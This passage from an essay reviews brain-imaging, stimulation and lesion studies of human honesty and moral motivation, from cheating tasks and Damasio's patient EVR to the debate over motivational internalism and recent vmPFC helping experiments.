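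Activity in the ACC and left IFG predicted cheating in trials held back for testing. The model scored 76 percent on a measure of how well it ranked cheating decisions above honest ones, where chance is 50 percent. Part of this score came from a separate baseline for each person, which captured their overall tendency to cheat. Speer's doctoral thesis, *The (Dis)Honest and (Un)Fair Brain* (2021), reports a score of 68 percent for a model that used the same regions without these baselines.

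### More direct signs of temptation

Activity in control regions is at best a sign of resisting temptation. Attraction to the reward itself might show up in the nucleus accumbens, a part of the ventral striatum. In the image task, when participants first saw the amount on offer, activity there rose with the amount about equally in honest people and cheaters. A difference appeared only during the decision about what to report, when participants with more activity there tended to cheat more. Honest participants therefore seem to have responded to money in general, but less so when getting it might require a lie.

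Greene and Nobuhito Abe had reported a related result in 2014, using one task to measure responses to expected rewards and another to measure honesty. *Overriding a moral default for honesty or dishonesty* (Abe, 2020) summarizes the findings in terms of will and grace. People with weak responses in the nucleus accumbens tended toward "graceful" honesty, while those with stronger responses needed control to be honest. This supports the idea that people differ in how much temptation they have to overcome.

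Speer and his colleagues also found that more honest participants had greater activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the temporoparietal junction when they had a chance to cheat. They interpreted this activity as thinking about oneself, and suggested that honest people were protecting their image of themselves as good. These regions overlap with the network that Greene's team had once associated with emotion, and they are also active when people think about other minds or imagine the future. The finding is hard to reconcile with the 2009 experiment, in which honest participants showed no extra activity when they admitted losses they could have avoided. If honest people do think about their self-image when they could cheat, their honesty may take more effort than the word "grace" suggests.

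### Replications and stimulation

In *Cognitive control promotes either honesty or dishonesty, depending on one's moral default*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) repeated the image task while recording electrical brain activity through the scalp with electroencephalography (EEG). All but one of the 33 participants also did a version of the Stroop task, in which a word such as "red" may appear in green letters. The pattern of brain activity during cognitive control in this separate task helped predict choices in the image task. According to the Society for Neuroscience, stronger theta waves, a brain rhythm associated with control, made people more likely to depart from their usual behavior in either direction. This is the best support for the default account, although the researchers may still have confused lies with mistakes.

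Abe had asked whether overriding a good default is the same process as overriding a bad one. In *Different Neural Mechanisms Underlie Non-habitual Honesty and Non-habitual Cheating*, Speer, Smidts and Boksem (2021) trained a classifier on patterns in the left IFG from the original scans. It was 78 percent accurate at telling apart the times when honest people cheated and the times when cheaters were honest. The researchers suggested that the region might respond to whether a choice breaks a moral norm, or that the two groups might be suppressing different things, such as a desire for money and a desire to think well of themselves.

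Behavioral experiments provide mixed evidence on whether honesty takes self-control. In Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022), *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, participants reported private die rolls while remembering strings of letters. Longer strings reduced lying in two of three experiments, as one would expect if lying takes more effort than honesty. But Li, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control in honesty and dishonesty under different conflict scenarios*, found that honest people took longer to answer than dishonest people when it was unclear which side of a square contained more dots and one answer paid better. The honest people may have been resisting the better-paid answer, or taking more care to be accurate.

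Brain stimulation can test whether control regions affect honesty. In *Increasing honesty in humans with noninvasive brain stimulation*, Maréchal, Cohn and colleagues (2017) passed a weak current through the scalp over the right DLPFC while people reported die rolls to earn money. According to the University of Zurich's *Brain stimulation influences honest behavior*, participants were less likely to cheat during stimulation. About 8 percent cheated at every opportunity, but stimulation did not change that share. Christian Ruff, one of the researchers, inferred that stimulation mainly affected people who felt a moral conflict.

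This result supports the will hypothesis for people who are torn. It provides little evidence about people who were already honest, since they had no cheating to reduce. The default account suggests that more control might even help such people cheat, but the experiment did not test this directly, because Speer's team had found the reversal in a different brain region.

Other stimulation studies have had mixed results. In *Perturbation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Makes Power Holders Less Resistant to Tempting Bribes* (2022), interfering with the right DLPFC weakened people's resistance to bribes. Wyss, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024) expected that inhibiting the left DLPFC would make people less willing to give up personal benefits for the environment, but it made them more willing. The researchers speculated that their participants, who were unusually pro-environmental, had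 needed self-control to make the selfish choice. That explanation fits the default account, but they proposed it only after seeing the result.

### Why the honest participants were honest

People who are consistently honest in these experiments probably do not have to resist temptation each time, while people who often cheat seem to need more self-control when they tell the truth. This may explain how honest people manage to be honest, but it does not explain what they care about.

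Honest choices without signs of self-control may come from habit, since someone who has reported facts accurately for years may do so in the scanner without considering lying. They may also come from inattention. All 14 honest participants in the coin task said afterward that they had known they could cheat, but a person can know this and rarely think about it during 90 minutes of button presses.

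Fear of detection is harder to dismiss. Greene and Paxton argued that worry about being caught should have produced extra brain activity when cheating was possible, and they found none. This argument has the same weakness as the one about temptation, because a person who decided at the start that cheating was too risky would not have needed to keep worrying. Four honest participants also suspected that the experiment was about lying or cheating. The researchers kept them in the analysis, partly because their design did not require honest people to have moral motives. The main findings held when these four were excluded.

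Some honest participants gave moral reasons, and one said "I was feeling moral", but Greene and Paxton declined to draw conclusions about motives from these reports. A lack of inner conflict is also not a sign of good character in itself. Abe notes that prisoners with more psychopathic traits responded faster, and with less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), when they decided to cheat.

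Changing the conditions of the task would help more to separate these explanations than repeating the same task with a more sensitive brain scan. A participant who is honest from fear should start to cheat once she is convinced that nobody can check her answers. One who is honest from habit may start to cheat if a reminder before each trial makes her consider lying. Someone who values honesty for its own sake should keep reporting her losses in both cases.

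## Patients who appear to know what is right and fail to act on it

People who cheat for money usually know that cheating is wrong, and many feel some reluctance to do it. Some patients with vmPFC damage also seem to know right from wrong, but they make one bad decision after another and appear unmoved by what they know. The neurologist Antonio Damasio called their condition "acquired sociopathy".

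Philosophers took an interest in these patients because of motivational internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act right necessarily brings some motivation to do it. On this view, nobody can sincerely judge that she ought to keep a promise and have no motivation to keep it. Adina Roskies has argued that patients with vmPFC damage do sincerely make moral judgments without any motivation to act on them.

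### Phineas Gage

The most famous patient of this kind is Phineas Gage. In 1848 he was working on a railroad in Vermont when an explosion drove an iron rod about three feet long through his left cheek and out of the top of his head, but he survived. According to May, Workman and colleagues in *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, he reportedly became more impulsive, vulgar and childish, though there is little reliable evidence about the details.

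Loring and Meador quote a local newspaper that described Gage soon after the accident as "in full possession of his reason". That was too early to notice a lasting change of character, and nobody tested his moral reasoning later. In 1994 Hanna Damasio and her colleagues used his preserved skull to estimate the path of the rod. They concluded that the rod had damaged the front of both frontal lobes, including part of the vmPFC, but nobody can check this against his brain.

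The surviving reports about Gage describe how he behaved but contain almost no evidence about how he judged right and wrong, so they can't show whether he kept his moral knowledge. *The neurobiology of moral sense*, a 2013 review, nevertheless states that his case showed "unequivocally" that moral judgment requires particular brain systems.

### Damasio's patient EVR

Researchers know much more about a patient called EVR. He had been prudent and responsible until age 35, when surgery for a brain tumor left him with damage to the vmPFC on both sides (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017). Damasio tells his story in *Descartes' Error* (1994), where he calls him Elliot.

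Elliot had been a good husband and father with a job at a business firm. After the operation he could still read and understand a client's documents, but he might spend a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date or by size. He lost that job and several others. He ignored his friends' warnings about a disreputable business partner, invested all his savings and went bankrupt. He divorced, married a woman his family and friends disapproved of, and divorced again.

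His intelligence, memory and attention were normal or better, and he passed tests that patients with frontal lobe damage often fail. Damasio and his student Paul Eslinger asked him, among other things, whether he would steal if he needed cash and would almost certainly not be caught. He answered much as the people in the laboratory would have. Another colleague, Jeffrey Saver, then gave him five tests of social and moral knowledge:

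| What Elliot had to do | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Think of possible actions | Someone has broken a spouse's flower pot and wants to prevent an angry reaction | Normal |
| Consider consequences | A bank teller hands someone too much money | Better than the comparison group |
| Find ways to reach a social goal | Someone moves to a new neighborhood and wants friends | Normal |
| Predict what will happen | Choose the cartoon that shows the likeliest outcome | Normal |
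| Resolve a moral dilemma and justify the answer | A man could steal a drug to save his wife's life | Between stages 4 and 5 of 5 |

The stages in the last row come from the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At stage 1 people reason about obedience and punishment, at stage 4 about maintaining the social order, and at stage 5 about individual rights and the social contract. Only about 11 percent of middle-class American men reach stage 5 by age 36, so Elliot reasoned at least as well as most men like him. But the scale measures how sophisticated a person's reasons are, not how much he cares about them.

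Damasio saw another limitation in the tests. Only the moral dilemma required Elliot to choose, and in real life other people respond to each choice, which forces another. Once, after listing many good options, Elliot added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!" Damasio concluded that the fault lay late in decision-making, at or near the point of choosing.

### Skin responses to disturbing pictures

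Damasio came to suspect that Elliot decided badly because he had lost much of his capacity to feel. Elliot described the collapse of his life without distress, and said that topics that had once stirred strong emotions in him no longer did.

To study this in a group of patients, Damasio and Daniel Tranel measured skin conductance. Emotional arousal slightly increases sweating, which lets a weak electric current pass more easily between two electrodes on the skin. They first checked that the patients' skin could respond at all, and found normal responses to a sudden noise or a deep breath.

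The patients then watched hundreds of slides, most of them bland but an occasional one disturbing. Healthy people and patients with damage outside the frontal lobes responded strongly to the disturbing pictures. The patients with frontal damage did not respond, although afterward they could describe the pictures and the fear or sadness in them. Damasio summed up the condition as "to know but not to feel". One patient remarked that he knew the pictures ought to disturb him but they did not.

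Antonio Damasio explained this failure to act with the somatic marker hypothesis. It proposes that people learn to associate kinds of action with bodily feelings, which help steer them toward good options and away from bad ones, and that patients with vmPFC damage can recall the facts but lack these feelings.

The experiment is good evidence that these patients respond less to emotional pictures. It is weaker evidence about moral motives, because the participants weren't judging or choosing anything. A person can also be motivated without measurable arousal, as when someone pays a routine bill because she thinks she owes it.

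### Roskies's argument

Roskies (2003), in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, called the patients "walking counterexamples" to internalism. Her argument has this structure:

1. Patients with vmPFC damage make moral judgments.
2. They understand these judgments and make them sincerely.
3. At least sometimes, they have no motivation to act on them.
4. Therefore, a sincere moral judgment does not necessarily bring motivation, and internalism is false.

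The conclusion follows from the premises, and a single real case would refute internalism, because internalists say that the connection between moral judgment and motivation is necessary. But bad behavior alone does not make a patient such a case. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral psychology, empirical work in* (2012) gives the example of someone who believes he should take a friend to the airport and lies to get out of it. His behavior is consistent with internalism if he had some motivation to go and something else outweighed it. Roskies needs patients with no such motivation. As evidence that her patients have none, the encyclopedia cites their weak skin responses and their own reports.

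Some internalists defend a weaker view, on which moral judgments motivate anyone who is fully rational or psychologically normal. Evidence from brain-damaged patients can't easily refute this view, since the patients may be neither. Roskies replied that internalism this weak is philosophically uninteresting. That seems right if "rational" just means "motivated by one's moral judgments", because the view is then true by definition. If internalists can define rationality independently of moral motivation, the weaker view is a substantive claim, and these patients do not count against it.

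### Do the patients have moral beliefs?

In 2006, Michael Cholbi challenged Roskies by denying that the patients hold the moral beliefs they express. He accepted that they understand moral concepts and reason well. But someone can see that if slavery is wrong, then selling people is wrong too, without believing that slavery is wrong.

Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replied that the patients also give ordinary answers to unconditional moral questions. To answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?" a person needs a moral premise that is not merely conditional. Cholbi could say that the patients only suppose the premise is true, but he would then have to explain why a brain injury turned their old beliefs into suppositions with the same content.

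Cholbi also argued that people who believe something characteristically act on it, and the patients don't. Roskies replied that if moral belief always brings the matching motivation, Cholbi has assumed the internalism he is defending, and if it only usually does, the patients may be exceptions. This is a good reply, but conduct is still evidence of what people believe. If a man said the ice on a lake was safe but refused to step on it, we would doubt that he believed it.

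Cholbi also argued that the patients are bad at reading other people's minds, so we should distrust what they report about their own. Roskies pointed out that the tests asked people to recognize a faux pas, which requires a sense of how someone else will feel. The same patients did well on standard tests of understanding that another person has a false belief. She also denied that people can recognize in themselves only those beliefs they could justifiably attribute to others. Pierre de Fermat, for example, could tell that he believed his famous theorem, even though he had no grounds for thinking that anyone else believed it.

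The patients' moral judgments may also be insincere. The philosopher R. M. Hare observed that people sometimes use moral words in an "inverted commas" sense, so that "stealing is wrong" means only that others call it wrong. Cholbi did not think the patients were doing this, but Yang, a philosopher at Xiamen University, argues that the experiments can't guarantee that the patients' judgments are sincere. Elliot's high score doesn't show that he meant what he said, since a well-informed person can give sophisticated reasons that he doesn't accept. Roskies answered that the same doubt applies to any participant in an experiment. She added that the patients often behave inappropriately in the laboratory too, so they are unlikely to be giving conventional answers to make a good impression.

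Roskies has the stronger argument. The simplest explanation of the patients' answers is that they believe what they say, though later controlled group studies found that they judge some dilemmas differently from other people.

### Hypothetical questions and real decisions

A patient may believe that stealing is wrong in general and still not reach a judgment about what he should do now. May and colleagues attribute a distinction of this kind to Kennett and Fine's *Internalism and the evidence from Psychopathy and "Acquired Sociopaths"*. The patients usually give normal answers about what people should do in hypothetical cases, but struggle to decide what to do themselves. For example, May and colleagues write that a patient may know it is impolite to discuss gory injuries at dinner, but be unsure whether that rules out a very funny story about a hike.

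If that is right, Elliot meant his remark about not knowing what to do literally. He could list and assess the options, but he did not reach the judgment "I ought to do this one". An internalist can then say that he made no judgment for motivation to accompany. Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, notes that she has not seen reports in which the patients express their judgments in terms of what they "ought" to do.

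Elliot's behavior in a card game is some evidence against this defense. In the game, designed by Damasio's colleague Antoine Bechara, players repeatedly choose a card from one of four decks. Every card from decks A and B wins $100 in play money, and every card from C and D wins $50, but some cards also carry penalties. The penalties are as high as $1,250 in A and B and average less than $100 in C and D. Healthy players generally switch to C and D within the first 30 cards. Patients with vmPFC damage kept choosing A and B, and halfway through the 100 turns they had run out of money and had to borrow more.

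Elliot played as the other patients did, but by the end he knew which decks were bad. When he played again a few months later, with different cards and labels, he did no better. This suggests that his trouble was not only working out which option was worse. The evidence is not decisive, because he may have realized which decks were bad only after making most of his choices, and because the stakes were financial, not moral.

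Philip Gerrans and Jeanette Kennett later argued that philosophers had overlooked how much moral judgment and moral agency depend on "mental time travel", the ability to imagine oneself in the past and in possible futures. *Metaethics and Mental Time Travel*, a reply to them, argues that someone can make moral judgments without being a moral agent, and that at least some people who lack the capacity for mental time travel seem to do so.

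Part of the disagreement is about which judgments internalism covers. Roskies's version applies to any belief that an act is right in given circumstances, which would include many of Elliot's answers to hypothetical questions. If internalists limit their claim to judgments people make about choices they are currently facing, his answers are no longer counterexamples. But they then concede that a person can hold many sincere moral beliefs without being motivated by them.

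### Is the motivation really missing?

In *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, Leary (2017) argues that the evidence doesn't show the patients are entirely unmotivated. She suggests that when deciding what to do, they form weaker judgments than other people about what they ought to do. Weaker judgments bring weaker motivation, which the desire for a larger or quicker reward then outweighs. Elliot might have judged, without much conviction, that he should finish sorting a client's papers, and then started reading one because it interested him more.

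This account fits the card game, in which the bad decks give larger immediate payouts. But conviction and motivation often diverge in healthy people. Two people may be equally certain that their government treats prisoners cruelly, and only one may care enough to protest. Leary therefore needs evidence beyond the patients' failure to act that their judgments are weaker. There is a little evidence of this. *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury* (Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues, 2021) lists an experiment in which eight patients with vmPFC damage had weaker implicit moral judgments, although these may differ from the judgments people make while deliberating.

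Even if Leary is wrong about weaker judgments, her objection to the evidence still holds. Patients with weak motivation could also make poor decisions and have flat skin responses. Yang thinks that using skin conductance to measure motivation at all is a misunderstanding. A more direct test would let patients do something they had just called right, and measure how much money or effort they would give up to do it.

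The patients' failures also extend beyond morality. Jasser cites the original report on EVR, according to which he needed two hours to get ready for work and spent some days entirely on shaving and washing his hair. She concludes that the patients have trouble with norms of every kind, including prudence, and that they are not clear counterexamples to a thesis about moral judgment. This is not enough by itself to defend internalism, because a man with no motivation to follow any of his judgments about what he ought to do would have none to follow his moral judgments.

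Elliot neglected his own interests at least as badly as anyone else's, so his behavior gives little reason to think that he had stopped caring about other people in particular. May and colleagues call "acquired sociopathy" a misleading label for this reason. They describe patients injured as adults as short on the gut feelings that guide decisions, rather than as callous, antisocial or remorseless. Jasser, however, includes low empathy and a lack of remorse among the symptoms. Whether psychopaths make moral judgments is a separate dispute.

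### Damage in childhood

People who suffer frontal damage as children often do worse on tests of moral reasoning than Elliot did. Lloyd and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of moral thinking after brain injury and concluded that earlier damage generally leads to greater impairment. Several of the case studies used Kohlberg's interview:

| Age at injury | Age at testing | Level of moral reasoning |
|---|---|---|
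| 3 months and 15 months | 23 and 20 | Preconventional (stages 1 and 2) |
| 7 days and 4 years | 31 and 26 | One preconventional, one early conventional |
| 7 years | 33 | Preconventional |
| 35 years (EVR) | 40 | Late conventional to early postconventional |

The two people in the first row had normal basic mental abilities and grew up in stable homes with siblings who behaved normally. Both stole, lied and threatened or attacked others, and neither showed guilt. Nobody noticed anything unusual about the woman injured at 15 months until she was three. *Prefrontal damage in childhood and changes in the development of personality* explains that early damage may become apparent only as a child's social life grows more demanding. The same paper traces such reports back to 1948, when Ackerly and Benton described a patient with very early damage as having a "primary social defect".

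A 2014 experiment compared eight people who suffered vmPFC damage before age 17 with patients injured as adults. Those injured early were more willing to approve of breaking moral rules or hurting someone for their own benefit. Those injured as adults rejected such acts about as often as healthy people did.

Roskies thinks that people need the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep or use them, and she takes the difference between early and late damage as support. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who have trouble forming new memories but can still recall events from before the injury. We don't doubt that these people believe their old memories, and she thinks we should not doubt that Elliot believed stealing was wrong. In her model, the injury disconnected his moral beliefs from the brain systems for emotion and motivation, so the connection between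 them is not a necessary one.

The childhood cases strengthen the claim that adults like Elliot retain moral knowledge they learned before their injuries. But there are few such cases, and the location of the damage varied. A brain injury in infancy can also affect friendships, schooling and responses to punishment for years, so poor moral reasoning at 20 may be partly an indirect result of the injury. The cases also do not show that the adults' retained beliefs fail to motivate them. Leary could accept that Elliot kept his old moral beliefs and still hold that he formed weak judgments when he had to act.

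Elliot's case shows that someone can answer moral questions well and still manage his life badly, so good answers are poor evidence of what will move a person to act. Damasio attributes the gap to lost feeling, Kennett and Fine to difficulty deciding for oneself, and Leary to weak judgments. The published evidence does not yet show which is right.

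## Group studies of frontal damage, moral judgment and helping

Elliot's case can't show how much of his trouble came from damage to his vmPFC and how much from his character and history. Group studies can help separate these causes. The best-known early ones tested moral judgments about hypothetical cases, and newer ones have measured how hard patients will work for another person.

### Sacrificing one person to save several

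Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 written scenarios to six patients who had suffered vmPFC damage on both sides as adults. The researchers compared these patients with 12 healthy people and 12 patients whose injuries had spared the regions most associated with emotion. All six vmPFC patients had weak skin responses to emotional pictures. A psychologist unaware of the study's hypotheses rated five of them as severely impaired in empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

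The researchers adapted the scenarios from the dilemmas that Greene's team had used in the scanner. Each one ended by asking "Would you" do a certain thing, so participants were predicting their own conduct as much as judging it. The vmPFC patients answered like everyone else when the scenario was not moral or the harm was impersonal. They differed only on the 21 personal dilemmas, which the researchers divided into two groups:

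- In eight "low-conflict" dilemmas, the comparison groups agreed almost unanimously. One example was abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The vmPFC patients rejected all eight acts too.
- In 13 "high-conflict" dilemmas, the comparison groups were divided. One example was smothering a baby to save a number of people. In every one of these, a larger share of the vmPFC patients approved.

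Across the high-conflict dilemmas, the vmPFC patients' odds of approving were 4.7 times those of healthy people and 5.4 times those of the other patients. If 30 percent of healthy people approved of an act, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean that about 67 percent of vmPFC patients did. Koenigs and his colleagues called these approvals "utilitarian" because they favor the act with the best total outcome.

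Healthy raters found the acts in the low-conflict dilemmas just as emotional, so if the patients had simply stopped minding harm, they should have accepted some of these acts as well. Koenigs and colleagues suggested that the patients rely on rules they still know, including not to harm people and to save as many as possible. These rules conflict only when harming someone would save others.

The word "utilitarian" describes the patients' answers, not their motives. *Low Levels of Empathic Concern Predict Utilitarian Moral Judgment* explains that such answers could come from stronger control over emotion or from weaker emotion. Weaker emotion fits these patients better, since their emotional responses were impaired and their reasoning was mostly normal, but it may not apply to healthy people who give the same answers. Utilitarians usually say that they are more reflective than other people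 and no colder. *Cold or calculating?* takes its title from this dispute.

Six patients is a very small sample, but other teams have found the same pattern. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* lists several such studies, including one in which Moretto and colleagues recorded weaker skin responses in vmPFC patients as they faced personal dilemmas. This helps fill a gap in the 2007 experiment, which did not measure emotion during the task.

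The effect is also not a general result of brain injury. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found the opposite in patients with damage to the hippocampus. These patients approved less often than healthy people of sacrificing one person, and their skin responses were stronger.

### The puzzle of unfair offers

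In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Koenigs and Daniel Tranel found that vmPFC patients reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007) pointed out in *Moral judgments, emotions and the utilitarian brain* that this does not fit a general blunting of emotion. People who reject an unfair offer are usually angry enough to give up money, so patients who felt little should accept more offers.

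Koenigs and his colleagues answered that vmPFC patients have weak compassion, shame and guilt but can be short-tempered when someone frustrates them directly. An unfair offer affects the patient's own money, whereas the dilemmas concern imaginary strangers.

Jorge Moll and Ricardo de Oliveira-Souza also argued in *Response to Greene* that the damage mainly affects feelings such as guilt and compassion. Greene had explained the patients' answers through his dual-process theory. If Moll and de Oliveira-Souza are right, the patients have lost feelings that lead people to help, and should help less even in simple situations where emotion and calculation do not conflict.

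### Failed attempts to harm

Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) studied more ordinary wrongs rather than far-fetched dilemmas in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*. They tested nine vmPFC patients, seven patients with other damage and eight healthy people. Participants read 24 short stories in which someone did or did not expect to cause harm, and did or did not cause it. In one story, a woman puts what she believes is poison in a friend's coffee, but it is sugar. Participants rated each act from 1 (forbidden) to 7 (permissible).

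The vmPFC patients judged failed attempts to harm as more permissible than either comparison group did. Their ratings of successful attempts, accidents and harmless acts did not differ significantly from the comparison groups' ratings. All nine patients rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidents, while the comparison groups tended to rate accidents as more permissible.

The patients judged accidents less harshly than deliberate harm, so they had not simply missed what the characters were thinking. Young and colleagues proposed that the patients understand a bad intention but have too little emotional response to it, because they respond weakly to things they must infer or imagine, and so they judge by the outcome. This would also explain the earlier result, since pushing one man to save five has a good outcome and a disturbing intention. But the researchers did not measure emotion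 during the task. Five of the nine patients had also taken part in the 2007 experiment, so the two results are not independent.

### Working for oneself and for a stranger

Judging a character's actions requires no sacrifice from a patient. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, Lockwood, Cutler and colleagues (2024) measured helping that required physical effort. They tested 25 patients with vmPFC damage, 15 patients with lesions elsewhere and 40 healthy people. Most of the lesions came from bleeding around the brain, and all were at least two years old.

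Each participant first squeezed a handheld device as hard as possible. In each trial they could rest and earn one credit, or work and earn between two and ten. Work meant squeezing at 30 to 70 percent of that maximum for at least one second. The credits went to the participant in 75 trials and to a stranger in another 75. Participants had seen only the stranger's gloved hand waving from behind a door. They believed the stranger would not know about their choices, so they had little reason to expect thanks or a favor in return. The stranger was working with the researchers, but no participant reported doubting the story.

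In many economic games, players can be generous only by giving up money, so a stingy player may care less about others or more about her own money. Lockwood and her colleagues avoided this problem by having participants help through physical effort (squeezing) instead of giving up money. They used trials in which participants worked for themselves to measure how much participants wanted money and disliked squeezing.

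The table compares the vmPFC patients with each of the other groups. An odds ratio below 1 means that the vmPFC patients chose to work less often.

| Measure | Compared with healthy people | Compared with patients with other lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Credits earned for the stranger | 27% fewer | 24% fewer |
| Credits earned for themselves | 5% fewer (not significant) | No difference |
| Odds ratio for choosing work, stranger | 0.33 | 0.23 |
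| Odds ratio for choosing work, self | 0.91 (not significant) | 1.01 (not significant) |

The researchers also modeled how effort reduced the value of a reward. The model that fitted best was:

value = reward − K × effort²

Doubling the effort therefore quadruples the amount subtracted. K measures how heavily effort counts, and each participant had one K for their own rewards and another for the stranger's. All three groups had a higher K for the stranger, meaning they were less willing to work for someone else than for themselves. The vmPFC patients' K for the stranger was about 2.2 times that of patients with other lesions, while their K for themselves was almost the same.

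When the vmPFC patients chose to work, they reached the required force in 95 percent of trials for themselves but only 87 percent of trials for the stranger. Healthy people reached it in 98 and 97 percent. Lockwood and colleagues called the patients' behavior "superficial prosociality", in which someone decides to help and then does not try hard enough. They report in their abstract that the patients used less force for others than both comparison groups did. The detailed results support this only for the comparison with healthy people, because the difference from patients with other lesions was not significant.

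### How strong is the evidence?

To claim that the damage affected helping in particular, the researchers had to show that the patients were normally motivated to work for themselves. Since a null result alone could not show this, they calculated Bayes factors for the absence of a difference:

| Measure, when working for themselves | Compared with healthy people | Compared with patients with other lesions |
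|---|---|---|
| Credits earned | 2.10 | 3.05 |
| Choosing to work | 3.57 | 3.13 |

Here a higher number means stronger evidence that the groups do not differ. The researchers treated anything above 3 as substantial evidence. Most of these figures are just above 3, and one is below it.

The vmPFC patients also seemed less sensitive to effort overall, whether they were working for themselves or for the stranger. They accepted 81 percent of the easiest offers of work, compared with 92 percent for healthy people, but the two groups were about equally willing to do the hardest work.

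Lockwood and her colleagues did not correct their follow-up comparisons for multiple testing, which makes false positives more likely. For choosing to work for the stranger, the P value (the probability of a difference at least this large if there were really none) was 0.034 against healthy people and 0.029 against the other patients. Both miss the 0.025 threshold that a standard correction for two comparisons would set. The central finding has stronger support from a better test, which is whether the gap between self and stranger was wider in the vmPFC patients than in each comparison group. The P values for this test were 0.003 and 0.010 for credits earned, and both were 0.002 for K.

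The study was not preregistered, and the experimenters knew which group each participant belonged to. According to Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, a reviewer worried that the vmPFC patients had much less education than the healthy people. The researchers repeated their analyses accounting for education, and the main results did not change.

### Medial and lateral damage

Lockwood and her colleagues then looked for the parts of the vmPFC where damage mattered most. For each small location damaged in at least five patients, they compared those patients with the patients who had no damage there. Damage on the medial surface, where the two hemispheres face each other, was associated with less willingness to work for the stranger and more willingness to work for oneself. The affected areas included the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, which lies below the front of the bundle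 of fibers that joins the hemispheres.

Among patients with vmPFC damage, those with damage farther to the side helped more than those with medial damage. The first version of the paper described lateral damage as "paradoxically" increasing the motivation to help. The reviewer objected that the analysis included only vmPFC patients, so those with lateral damage could simply have been closer to normal. The researchers dropped the word and made clear that the increase was relative to other vmPFC patients. The experiment does not show that lateral damage makes anyone more helpful than a healthy person.

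The reviewer also doubted that such varied injuries could distinguish neighboring areas so finely. The researchers agreed that the boundaries differ between people and said they were not proposing a sharp dividing line.

### Learning to reward others

In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions disrupt learning to reward others*, Gueguen, Cutler and colleagues (2025) removed physical effort from the task. They tested 28 patients with vmPFC damage, 21 with other lesions and 124 healthy people. Participants repeatedly chose between two symbols, one of which won points 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. The points earned money for the participant in some blocks and for a stranger in others. In a third set, the points were worth nothing, which measured how well participants could learn without a reward.

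The vmPFC patients did worse when the stranger benefited than when nobody did, and neither comparison group showed this difference. When choosing for the stranger, they picked the better symbol only 57 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than chance. They could learn the task, since they did better than chance in the other two conditions.

The researchers used a model in which people learn from prediction errors, the differences between what they expected and what they got:

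new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

If someone expects 50 points and wins 100, a learning rate of 0.2 raises her estimate to 60. When outcomes were at least as good as expected, the vmPFC patients had a lower learning rate for the stranger than when nobody benefited. When outcomes were worse than expected, their learning rate was higher for the stranger than for themselves. They therefore learned too little from the stranger's wins and too much from the stranger's losses.

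The patients also learned differently for themselves. Both comparison groups chose more accurately when they themselves benefited than when nobody did, but the vmPFC patients did not. This makes it harder to say that the patients kept their self-interest and lost only their interest in others.

Another possible explanation is a learning impairment. Kumaran, Warren and Tranel (2015), in *Damage to the Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Learning from Observed Outcomes*, found that vmPFC patients have trouble learning by watching the results of actions that are not their own. This explanation fits the newer task only partly, because patients had to learn from rewards that went to someone else but made the choices themselves.

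The lesion analysis again implicated the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex. Damage there was associated with slower learning from the stranger's wins, and brain scans had linked a closely matching location to this kind of learning. The agreement with the grip experiment is encouraging, but it is not an independent replication, because both teams recruited from the same database of 453 neurological patients and many of the same people probably took part in both.

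### What it means for a region to be necessary

The grip study supports the claim that people, on average, need an intact vmPFC to help as much as they otherwise would. Its title calls the vmPFC "necessary" for prosocial motivation, but the results do not show that it is necessary in the strictest sense, that nobody without a working vmPFC could be motivated to help. Two of the vmPFC patients accepted 96 and 97 percent of the offers to work for the stranger. Their injuries may have left enough of the region intact, since the patients' lesions ranged from 0.02 to about 10 cubic centimeters.

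A region can be necessary for helping without containing the motive to help. Disconnecting the telephone at an ambulance station would stop the crews from going out, but they would still want to help. Similarly, the vmPFC might estimate what a reward is worth to another person, and someone could use that estimate out of compassion, duty or a desire for gratitude. A lesion can also cut nerve fibers that pass through the damaged area, so the lost function may depend on regions that look healthy on a scan.

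The patients' surviving brain circuits had at least two years to adapt, so the experiments may underestimate what the vmPFC normally does. People can also lose jobs and friendships after an injury, which may change how they treat strangers. Patients with other lesions help to control for these effects only if the effects are similar in both groups. Nobody measured how helpful the patients were before their injuries.

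"vmPFC" is also an imprecise label. Lockwood and her colleagues note that it refers to a function rather than an anatomical area, and that the region contains several distinct types of tissue. Patients with the same label may therefore have different injuries and symptoms. Most of the six patients in the 2007 experiment had severely reduced empathy, according to ratings based on interviews and relatives' reports. The 28 patients in the learning experiment rated their own empathy about as highly as healthy people rated theirs. Either the groups really differed or the 28 patients misjudged their own empathy. In both cases, it is risky to treat the findings as describing one kind of patient.

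### Why the patients might work less for a stranger

Moll and de Oliveira-Souza's account predicts the main result of the grip experiment, since patients who have lost compassion should work less for a stranger. Several other explanations predict it too. Healthy people may work for a stranger partly because they would feel guilty if they rested. Earlier experiments suggest that vmPFC patients feel less guilt, so they could rest more comfortably even if they cared about others as much as before. They may also feel less bound by a duty to be fair. The researchers did not ask participants whether they thought they ought to help, so the experiment cannot show whether the patients failed to act on a moral judgment, as Roskies thinks such patients do.

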